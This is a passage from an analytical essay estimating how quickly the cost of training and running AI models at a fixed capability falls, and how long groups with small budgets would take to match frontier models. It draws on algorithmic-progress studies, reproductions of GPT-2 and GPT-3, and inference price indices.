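The formula also treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who worked on the studies of task length and compute bottlenecks described earlier, has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than estimated, and Epoch AI calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

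### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks are closer than loss to what people want from a model, but most can't track a long trend because old models score close to zero on new tests and new models score close to the maximum on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and assumed that a model's score follows an S-curve in the difference between the two. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

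They related a model's capability s to its training compute C as follows:

$$s = k \ln C + b$$

Here k measures how much extra compute increases capability, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2, because those models share training methods and data. They then used k to calculate b for the most capable models of each date and measured how fast b rose.

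The average value of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's improvement with compute alone, a developer would need to raise ln C by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. So the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models in three families. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly improvement factor of about 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of about 20. A lower k means that added compute raises capability less, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much, and they put the full range of the yearly factor at 1 to 50.

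The choice of models also affects the central estimate, which rose to 9 when the analysis used the models with the best methods for their date instead of those with the highest capability. A large developer can set a capability record with mediocre methods by spending more on compute, so the most capable models don't always use the best methods.

### Matching an earlier model with less compute

The most direct approach is to find a later model that does as well as an earlier one and compare their training compute. If the later model appears m months afterwards, the yearly improvement is

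$$g = \left(\frac{C_{\text{earlier}}}{C_{\text{later}}}\right)^{12/m}$$

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better on a range of tests. Training it took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a tenth as much as the older model. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold (10^1.6) per year.

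Aaron Scher of MIRI, who also worked on the draft treaty, applied this approach to models from 2023 to 2025. He set score levels on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each level, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Epoch AI reports that the median improvement across the levels was 16-fold a year. When he weighted the levels by how much he trusted them, the average was almost 60-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

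The formula exaggerates yearly progress when two models come out close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million times. One of Scher's score levels has a milder version of the same problem and gives a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute, reached that level first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with roughly a tenth as much. Anthropic was already using better methods than xAI, so the tenfold difference doesn't reflect a week of progress.

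Critics made this point about the whole estimate, arguing that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model made up for inefficient methods with extra compute, so they are easier to catch up with than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Removing both models lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16. The objection therefore weakens the figure of 60 much more than the figure of 16.

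The two sides also made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later some model would match its score with a twentieth of that compute, and one of his critics predicted about a thirteenth. Both expected much faster progress than threefold a year.

An older estimate from image recognition is much lower. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The longer period and single narrow task reduced the effect of outliers, but the result may also have little bearing on language models.

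### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The 2024 study covered pre-training up to 2023, while Scher's comparison also includes post-training improvements, which became far more important over the next two years. Epoch AI cites a study that found individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. No one has a reliable yearly rate for post-training progress, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it.

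The developers of the best closed models rarely publish their pre-training compute, so these models may be missing from the data. If OpenAI's o1 reached some score before Grok 3 and with less compute, for example, leaving it out would make the line start too high and the improvement look too fast. Leaving out a very efficient closed model at the end of the line would make the improvement look too slow. It isn't clear which error is larger.

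In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one, but the usual estimates count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A small group really does save this compute, because someone else has already trained the larger model. Ho and colleagues' main estimate excludes models known to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose distillation. Including the known distilled models changed the estimate only slightly, from about 6 to about 5.

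Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from better training data, although he also sees signs that new algorithms had begun to contribute more. Epoch AI finds the argument about data at least partly convincing. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The designs of the two models don't seem different enough to explain that. Meanwhile, developers have moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on heavily processed text, much of it written by other models.

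**Thinking for longer.** Reasoning models do better on tests partly because they compute more before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, writes so many more tokens per answer than Qwen2.5-72B that it can cost more to use. Someone who needs a few important answers would hardly notice the extra cost, but a group that wanted to run thousands of copies would have moved part of the cost from training to inference.

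Later models may also have been trained more on the kinds of questions found in benchmarks, which would make them look more capable than they are. Epoch AI thinks this inflates the estimates only a little, because models generalise to some extent.

Several well-known estimates agree on an improvement of a factor of 3 or 4 a year, but partly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some of these figures describe the cost of training a model and others the cost of using one.

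### An experiment with data and models

Most of these estimates compare models that companies released. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a controlled experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each run. The largest runs would cost about $22 each at the middle values of Denain and Wu's formula.

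Patel and Han compared the 2019 model recipe and data directly with those of 2025, and found that the compute needed for a given test score had fallen by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. This is less than the factor of 44 you would get by multiplying the separate reductions of 12 from better data and 3.7 from better model recipes.

This is the cleanest of the estimates because it doesn't rely on guesses about what a company spent, but it is probably too low for a group with millions of dollars. The tests were easy, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. The experiment left out post-training and synthetic data, and many innovations only help larger models or longer texts. Patel and Han think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test with small models can't show.

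However, better data could matter less at a larger scale. A small model has little capacity, so wasting some of it on worthless text hurts performance, while a large model can absorb more of that text. Filtering also has a limit, because most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of text by selecting from it.

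### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Hans Gundlach, who led the work on "meek models", offers another explanation for the high estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), he, Fogelson and colleagues argue that the most important improvements save more compute in larger training runs, so much of the apparent progress comes from using the same inventions on a larger scale.

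Researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network mostly used in language research before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. The researchers trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and measured how far the loss stayed above an estimated minimum of 1.9.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring its loss within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5. The transformer's advantage grew because its loss falls faster as compute rises, with a scaling exponent of 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. An improvement that helped equally at every scale would leave the exponent unchanged.

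Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had cut the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains since the LSTM gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement at that scale was 7.9-fold.

Switching to Chinchilla's balance between model size and data was another gain that grew with scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to increase model size much faster than the amount of text, which wasted a larger share of compute in larger training runs. By the paper's formula, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

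Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all the gains since the LSTM to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the table gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Reduction in compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
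| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the progress in training methods. In total, training methods improved by the equivalent of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over about the same period might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips.

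The estimate for 2023 extrapolates more than four orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP per run. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. In these checks, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

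### What this means for a small budget

If gains depend on scale, efficiency can appear to rise even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a developer keeps using the same modern transformer design but increases its training compute 4.1-fold every year, the average rate for notable models. The design's efficiency then seems to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

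If a group's budget is constant, its training compute grows by a factor of about 1.49 a year, only because chips improve. By the same relationship, its apparent efficiency would rise by only about 15% a year. An estimate based on developers with fast-growing budgets would therefore overstate how quickly this group's models improve.

The leader's advantage also grows. Suppose a leader has 250 times as much compute as a follower, and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. Matching the leader's new model with an LSTM would take about 2,100 times as much compute as matching the follower's, because 250 raised to the ratio of the two exponents, 0.093/0.067, is about 2,100.

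However, a $10 million run is large by the standards of these experiments. It uses about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 350 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues put total progress at 3,360-fold. A group with that budget already has the full benefit of the transformer.

Scale dependence is also less of an obstacle to repeating an old capability than to keeping up with the leaders, because the savings depend on the size of the run being reproduced. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is greatest for large runs, so if a leader had trained a huge LSTM, a group with a transformer could match it with a tiny fraction of the compute. The next invention of this kind could reduce the cost of matching today's largest models in the same way.

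But the transformer can't provide that saving again, because today's frontier models already use it. Without it, the reduction in the table above is about 9.6-fold. From 2017 to 2023, that is only about 1.5-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's 1.57. The two calculations measure different things, since Gundlach and colleagues left better data out of their total, but both suggest that pre-training can improve quite slowly between major inventions. A small group that wants to reproduce today's frontier quickly would need another such invention, or large gains from post-training and distillation.

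A group that tests ideas on small models could discard the next such invention if its advantage appeared only in large training runs. However, a method like the one Byrnes expects would show its value on small computers.

### Low, middle and high rates

Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods and data, including post-training, reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability by about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The table combines three measured values from within or near that interval with the estimates for chips.

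| | Chips, per year | Methods and data, per year | Combined, per year | Time for the cost to halve | Cost of a $100 million run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.37 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.57 (Patel and Han) | 2.2 | 11 months | $22 million |
| Middle | 1.49 (Epoch AI) | 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 8.9 | 4 months | $1.3 million |
| High | 1.49 (Epoch AI) | 16 (Scher's median) | 24 | 2.6 months | $180,000 |

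Almost all of the spread comes from methods and data. The factor of 4.5 in the earlier examples falls between the low and middle rates, so it is cautious but reasonable. The table leaves out the estimate of 60 because it depends heavily on a few unusual models.

The middle rate is the best single guess for a group trying to reproduce a capability that others already have, since it can use published methods and distillation. The low rate is more plausible if the leaders stop publishing and prevent distillation, or if progress in post-training slows. The high rate will hold only if the unusually fast gains of 2023 to 2025 continue, and some of them, such as the switch to reasoning models, may be hard to repeat.

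Patel and Han suggest running their experiment on a larger scale, which would narrow the range considerably. Seven model recipes and seven text collections make 49 combinations. At 10²² FLOP each, one run of every combination would cost about $1.1 million in rent, before any tuning. If the yearly improvement were far above 1.57, scale would explain much of the difference between the low and middle rates. If it stayed near 1.57, most of the difference would have to come from post-training, distillation and longer reasoning.

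To measure those too, researchers could apply each year's post-training methods to the same base models and test the results on new, unpublished problems, with a fixed limit on computing per answer. They would also have to run the experiment with and without outputs from a stronger model to see how much of a small group's progress depends on the leaders.

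## What it has cost to repeat or use earlier capabilities

A few people have reproduced an earlier capability and published the training cost, which can be used to check the low, middle and high rates. The yearly factor in this table is the number the cost would have to be divided by each year to give the total saving between the two dates.

| Capability | Original cost | Later cost | What the repetition matched | Yearly factor |
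|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | 93% accuracy on one test | 3.8 |
| GPT-2 | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (January 2026) | one score that combines 22 tests | 2.5 |
| GPT-3 | at least $4.6 million (2020) | about $460,000 (2022) | "the same performance", by the company's own claim | 3.2 |

The factors for ImageNet and GPT-3 are rough because only the years are known. If Mosaic made its claim two and a half years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, the GPT-3 factor drops to 2.5.

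All three factors are above the low rate of 2.2 a year, but below the 4.5 used in most of the earlier examples and far below the middle rate of 8.9. After seven years of decline at the middle rate, training GPT-2 in 2026 would cost about one cent. At the low rate it would cost about $170, which is much closer to the actual $73.

The ImageNet figure is consistent with separate estimates of progress in chips and methods. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying by 1.41 for better chips gives a combined factor of about 3.6 a year. The $5 classifier was matched to the original on only one test, so it could still be worse on photographs unlike those in ImageNet.

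### Training GPT-2 and GPT-3 again

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. Each chip rented for $8 an hour at the time, which puts the total at $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, trained a model that beat GPT-2's score after three hours on eight rented H100s. He used nanochat, his open-source project for training small language models. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years.

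Others have probably beaten that time since. Apidog, a company that makes tools for programmers, reports a run that took 1.65 hours and cost $48. At the $24 an hour that Karpathy assumed, it would have cost $40. The yearly factor rises only to 2.6 if the cost is $48, or 2.7 if it is $40.

Willison (2024) reported that Karpathy's earlier program, llm.c, could train a GPT-2 model in 90 minutes on eight A100 chips. This result doesn't belong in the same series as the $43,000 figure because it is for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, while the $43,000 paid for the version with 1.5 billion.

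In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits the saving to better chips, software, algorithms and data, and says that 600-fold is probably an underestimate of what is possible. If chips account for a factor of 1.41 a year, everything else accounts for a factor of about 1.8, close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured, also with small models.

Karpathy matched GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The combined score is better than a single test, but it can be noisy, according to a copy of the project's documentation hosted by Mintlify. It may also overstate the model's general ability, because the training text came from FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. Such text should help a model more with exam-style questions than with tasks such as imitating a casual conversation. A model that matches GPT-2's CORE score could therefore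 be weaker than GPT-2 at tasks that nobody tested.

The $73 also leaves out the cost of experiments before the final run. Many of the improvements came from another open project, so Karpathy didn't have to pay to discover them.

GPT-3 is the most relevant of the three because its training cost was within a small group's budget, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Pilz and colleagues report Mosaic's figure as a claim, and Mosaic sold model training. The claim is still plausible. Chips improving by a factor of 1.41 a year would have halved the cost in two years, which leaves a factor of 5 for better methods. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, published in 2022, could explain all of that. If it did, most of the saving came from a single improvement, and nobody should expect it to recur every two years.

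Cheaper chips alone would have lowered the cost much more slowly. Renting the computing power for GPT-3's original 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP would still cost about $700,000, using the middle values in Denain and Wu's formula. Rerunning the 2020 method on recent chips would therefore cost more than Mosaic said it needed in 2022.

### How much weight the repetitions can bear

These cases favour the lower part of the range of estimates, but they don't rule out the middle rate for today's frontier models.

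Two of them involve very small training runs. In 16-bit arithmetic, eight H100s can perform at most about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three hours, and a real run achieves perhaps half of that. If the most important inventions save more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue, GPT-2 is too small to show their full value. The repetitions also leave out most of the progress in post-training. Karpathy was trying to match a model from before post-training became important, and he used tests suited to models without it.

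People also have less reason to look for savings on GPT-2, where they can save at most $73, than on a frontier run, where greater efficiency can save a company millions of dollars. Researchers who worked full time on repeating GPT-2 might find a much cheaper method. The published cost is therefore an upper limit on the cost of repeating it, and the true rate of improvement could be higher than the table indicates.

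### The price of using a model

The price of using an old capability has fallen faster than the cost of training it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites Stanford's AI Index, a million tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The price fell about 19-fold per year.

The price per token can mislead, because one model may need many more tokens than another to do the same job. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost was about a third as high.

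In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given score, including all the tokens a model uses. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by 47% a quarter from 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

In the most striking example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost fell much faster than average. OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question at a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, less than 1/700 of o3's cost.

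The cost of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the study, reports an average decline of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score and 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates are equivalent to a 75-fold decline per year at first and a 4.7-fold decline per year later. Anyone who extrapolates from the first few months will therefore expect an old capability to become far cheaper than it does.

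Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the three researchers behind the "meek models" argument, found a slower rate in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied archived prices by the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. It fell 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The programming estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price rise.

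They too found that the highest scores got cheaper fastest. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the slowest price decline. It uses a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, comparing listed prices per token across the whole market, adjusted for each model's capability. The index fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

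| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | cheapest way to reach a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of a score among best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | about 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | listed price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's index falls slowly because it values an improvement at its market price. The average listed price rose by about 7% a year. Models became much more capable meanwhile, but at any one time a better model cost only moderately more than a worse one, so the adjustment for capability was modest. The index also counts every model on sale, while Emberson and Roodman count only the cheapest one that is good enough.

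The adjustment is uncertain. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that developers may have trained on the questions. Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated yearly fall from 40–59% to 29–32%, depending on the statistical method.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the result for tasks that an earlier version of the paper reported. The inconclusive finding doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman, because the data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set their lowest prices.

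The price of the cheapest adequate model is the relevant one for a group with one narrow job. Most customers won't save as much, since they don't switch models every time a cheaper one appears. Both high estimates also depend on benchmark scores, and a small model that does well on an exam may be unreliable at other work.

### Why the bill at the frontier rises

The cost of running the record-setting model rose even as the price of a fixed score fell. Gundlach and colleagues estimate an increase of 3- to 18-fold a year across their three benchmarks, though only five to seven models set records on each.

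The two trends are compatible because each new record takes more computing. If a given amount of model use becomes f times cheaper while the next record needs m times as much of it, then

$$\text{new bill} = \text{old bill} \times \frac{m}{f}$$

If the price falls tenfold and use grows a hundredfold, total spending rises tenfold. The extra computing comes from larger models and longer reasoning before each answer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

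Some apparent progress therefore comes from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast with the cost of running the test held constant. They found a much smaller effect in mathematics and programming, and suggest that those subjects gained more from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's answers without making each one more expensive.

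The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning raises the cost of use, because it mostly helps models make good use of longer answers. Epoch AI agrees that the first use of a new ability can be expensive but thinks the high cost is temporary. If an AI first completes a complicated programming job for $50,000 and the price then falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 two years later.

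The current cost of the longest tasks is hard to determine. Models perform better as more money is spent on a task, up to a point where further spending stops helping. METR sometimes spent just enough to reach that point and sometimes many times more, so, as Ord points out, its total spending on a model doesn't show how much money that performance required.

A small group that can afford to train a model matching an old record may still have to wait for shorter reasoning and cheaper chips before it can afford to run the model as the record-setter did.

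### From the price of use to the cost of training

It would be tempting to read the 13-fold fall as the rate at which training gets cheaper. But a customer's bill is roughly

$$\text{price of a task} = \text{tokens used} \times \text{computing cost per token} \times \text{markup}$$

and each part can shrink while the cost of training stays the same.

**The markup** depends on competition. The developer that first reaches a new level can charge extra until others catch up. This may be why prices fall fastest just after a record is set, but Emberson and Roodman didn't test this explanation. Discounts also change prices without any technical change. Forkast reports that Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 at half its standard price, and that the full price will apply from January.

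Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of markups by looking only at open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to these models, so the price should stay close to the cost of running them. That price fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper chips leaves a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. On AIME, prices fell 2.5 times as fast for all best-value models as for open ones, and they take this kind of difference as a sign of shrinking markups.

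The factor of 3 depends on the choice of models. Across all open-weight models, rather than only the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than chips improved.

**The computing cost per token** falls when a smaller model can do the work of a larger one. Distillation often makes this possible, but the cost of training the larger model can't be inferred from the smaller one's low price. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only expense, which makes it cheaper to run but more expensive to train. Better software for running models doesn't change what they cost to train.

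A developer can charge very little for the use of a model that was expensive to train, because it spreads the training cost over many customers. If it sells 10¹⁵ tokens, adding 10 cents to the price per million tokens recovers $100 million.

Average prices reflect the cost of training even less closely. Fortune (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March. But frontier models' share of their use also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45%, so part of the saving probably came from choosing weaker models.

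The falling price of using a model is still some evidence about the cost of training, because cheaper chips reduce both, as do methods that let a smaller model learn as much from the same data. The open-weight estimate of a factor of about 3 a year is therefore a reasonable sign that methods have kept improving, though it can't separate the effect of new training methods from that of distillation.

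How soon a group could afford to train its own model depends heavily on the rate used. If training costs fell 13-fold a year, a $100 million run would fit a $10 million budget in about 11 months. At the rates from the ImageNet and GPT-2 repetitions, that would take between 1.7 and 2.5 years.

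## When today's frontier becomes affordable, and where the frontier is by then

Suppose a training run costs F today, and the cost of matching its result falls by a factor of E every year. After t years the same result costs F/Eᵗ. A group with a constant budget B can afford it when the cost has fallen to B, which takes

$$T = \frac{\ln(F/B)}{\ln E}$$

years. Here E is the yearly gain in compute efficiency. The formula is the earlier one for the lag between two constant budgets, with F in place of the leader's budget.

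For a run that costs $500 million and a group with $1 million, F/B is 500. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and methods by a factor of 3, E is 4.47, and the wait is 6.21/1.50, or about 4.2 years. Over that time better chips would reduce the cost about fivefold and better methods about 96-fold. The group would therefore have to match today's best model with roughly 1% of the computing operations that went into it.

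### What the largest runs cost now

The $500 million is an assumption, taken from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. No public estimate covers the leading closed models of 2026. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and still puts the most expensive known training run at about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Woodward and Rogoyski put the training programmes of 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They also cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, based partly on a consultancy's figures.

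Company accounts allow a rough check. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took 10 to 23% of research compute. If the share is similar at Anthropic, all its final runs in those six months cost about $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion, which could include a single $500 million run but not a $2 billion one.

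Models now in training may cost more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. If the cost of the largest runs had kept growing 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, it would be about $3 billion by the end of 2026. The assumption of $500 million is therefore more likely too low than too high.

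The wait depends only weakly on F. Doubling F adds ln 2/ln E years, which is less than six months when E is 4.47. If the largest runs cost $2 billion, the group with $1 million waits 5.1 years instead of 4.2.

### How long a small group waits

The dates below are counted from the end of 2026. Every row uses a rate of 1.49 for chips except the lowest, which uses the slower long-run rate of 1.37.

| Methods and data, per year | With chips (E) | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $1 million |
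|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 2.15 | 5.1 years (early 2032) | 8.1 years (early 2035) |
| 3 | 4.47 | 2.6 years (mid-2029) | 4.2 years (early 2031) |
| 6 | 8.94 | 1.8 years (late 2028) | 2.8 years (late 2029) |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1.2 years (early 2028) | 2.0 years (end of 2028) |
| 60 | 89.4 | 0.9 years (late 2027) | 1.4 years (mid-2028) |

At the cautious rate of 3 and the middle rate of 6, the group with $1 million could afford today's frontier between late 2029 and early 2031, and a group with $10 million could afford it between late 2028 and mid-2029. The repetitions of ImageNet, GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed slower progress, at 2.5- to 3.8-fold a year for chips and methods combined. At those rates, the group with $1 million would wait 4.7 to 6.8 years.

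Even at 60× per year, the extreme rate from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a group with $1 million can't train today's best model until mid-2028.

A group that receives $1 million every year could also save all of it. After about 3.3 years, it would have $3.3 million and the cost would have fallen to the same amount, so it could afford today's frontier capability about ten months earlier than if it spent only $1 million at a time.

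The formula also works for much smaller budgets. With E at 4.47, the cost of matching today's frontier falls to $10,000 after 7.2 years, in early 2034. With E at 8.94, it takes 4.9 years. Barnett warns that governments would probably lose the ability to control AI by controlling computing power if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows whether today's frontier models are that dangerous.

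### How far behind the group is

While the group waits, the leaders train larger models. Suppose they multiply the cost of their largest run by g each year. The frontier model of s years ago cost F/gˢ when it was new, and matching it has since become Eˢ times cheaper, so it now costs F/(gE)ˢ. The group's lag is the value of s at which this equals its budget:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln(F/B)}{\ln E + \ln g}$$

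With E at 4.47 and g at 3.5, the group with $1 million is now 2.3 years behind the frontier, and a group with $10 million is 1.4 years behind. The value of g comes from Epoch AI, which reports that the cost of frontier training has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Total compute spending, which includes serving customers, has grown at similar rates, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

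These lags are probably too short, because they assume a frontier run will cost $500 million at the end of 2026, but Grok 4 had already cost that much in mid-2025. Between GPT-4 ($40 million, March 2023) and Grok 4, Epoch AI's cost estimates rise about threefold a year. At that rate, $1 million at the end of 2026 would match a frontier model from around the start of 2024, a lag of about 3.0 years. With $10 million, the lag would be 2.1 years.

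The leaders' growth lengthens the lag every year by

$$\frac{\ln g}{\ln E + \ln g}$$

which is 0.46 years at these rates. (The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues used for "meek models" give 0.48.) The group with $1 million is therefore 2.3 years behind at the end of 2026, 3.2 years behind at the end of 2028, and 4.2 years behind in early 2031, when it matches the frontier of 2026.

If the leaders' spending kept growing at this rate, by then they would be spending $91 billion on a single run, nearly twice what OpenAI committed to all its computing in 2026. They would have about 90,000 times the group's effective compute. If their spending grew only 2.4-fold a year, the run would cost $19 billion, and the ratio would be about 19,000.

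### What it costs to stay one year behind

Woodward and Rogoyski claim that a follower can always build last year's model. This is plausible for a determined state, but a small group cannot afford it.

To stay one year behind, a follower needs a budget of F/(gE). With E at 4.47 and g at 3.5, gE is 15.6, so the follower has to spend about a sixteenth of what the leader spends, or $32 million today. It must then raise its budget as fast as the leader does, to $112 million next year and $390 million the year after. By the end of 2031, matching the previous year's frontier model would cost $17 billion.

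Staying two years behind the leader costs 1/245 of the leader's budget. That is $2 million today, which a small group can afford, but it will pass $10 million in early 2028.

Faster progress in methods makes last year's model cheaper, as the table shows for g at 3.5.

| Methods and data, per year | Lag today with $10 million | Lag today with $1 million | Lag added each year | Cost today of last year's frontier |
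|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 0.62 years | $66 million |
| 3 | 1.4 years | 2.3 years | 0.46 years | $32 million |
| 6 | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 0.36 years | $16 million |
| 16 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 0.28 years | $6 million |
| 60 | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.22 years | $1.6 million |

If methods improve 16-fold a year, a group with $10 million can build last year's frontier model now. But the leaders' budgets are growing, and in about five months a year-old frontier model would cost more than the group has. If methods improve 60-fold a year, that would take about a year and a half.

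### Three changes

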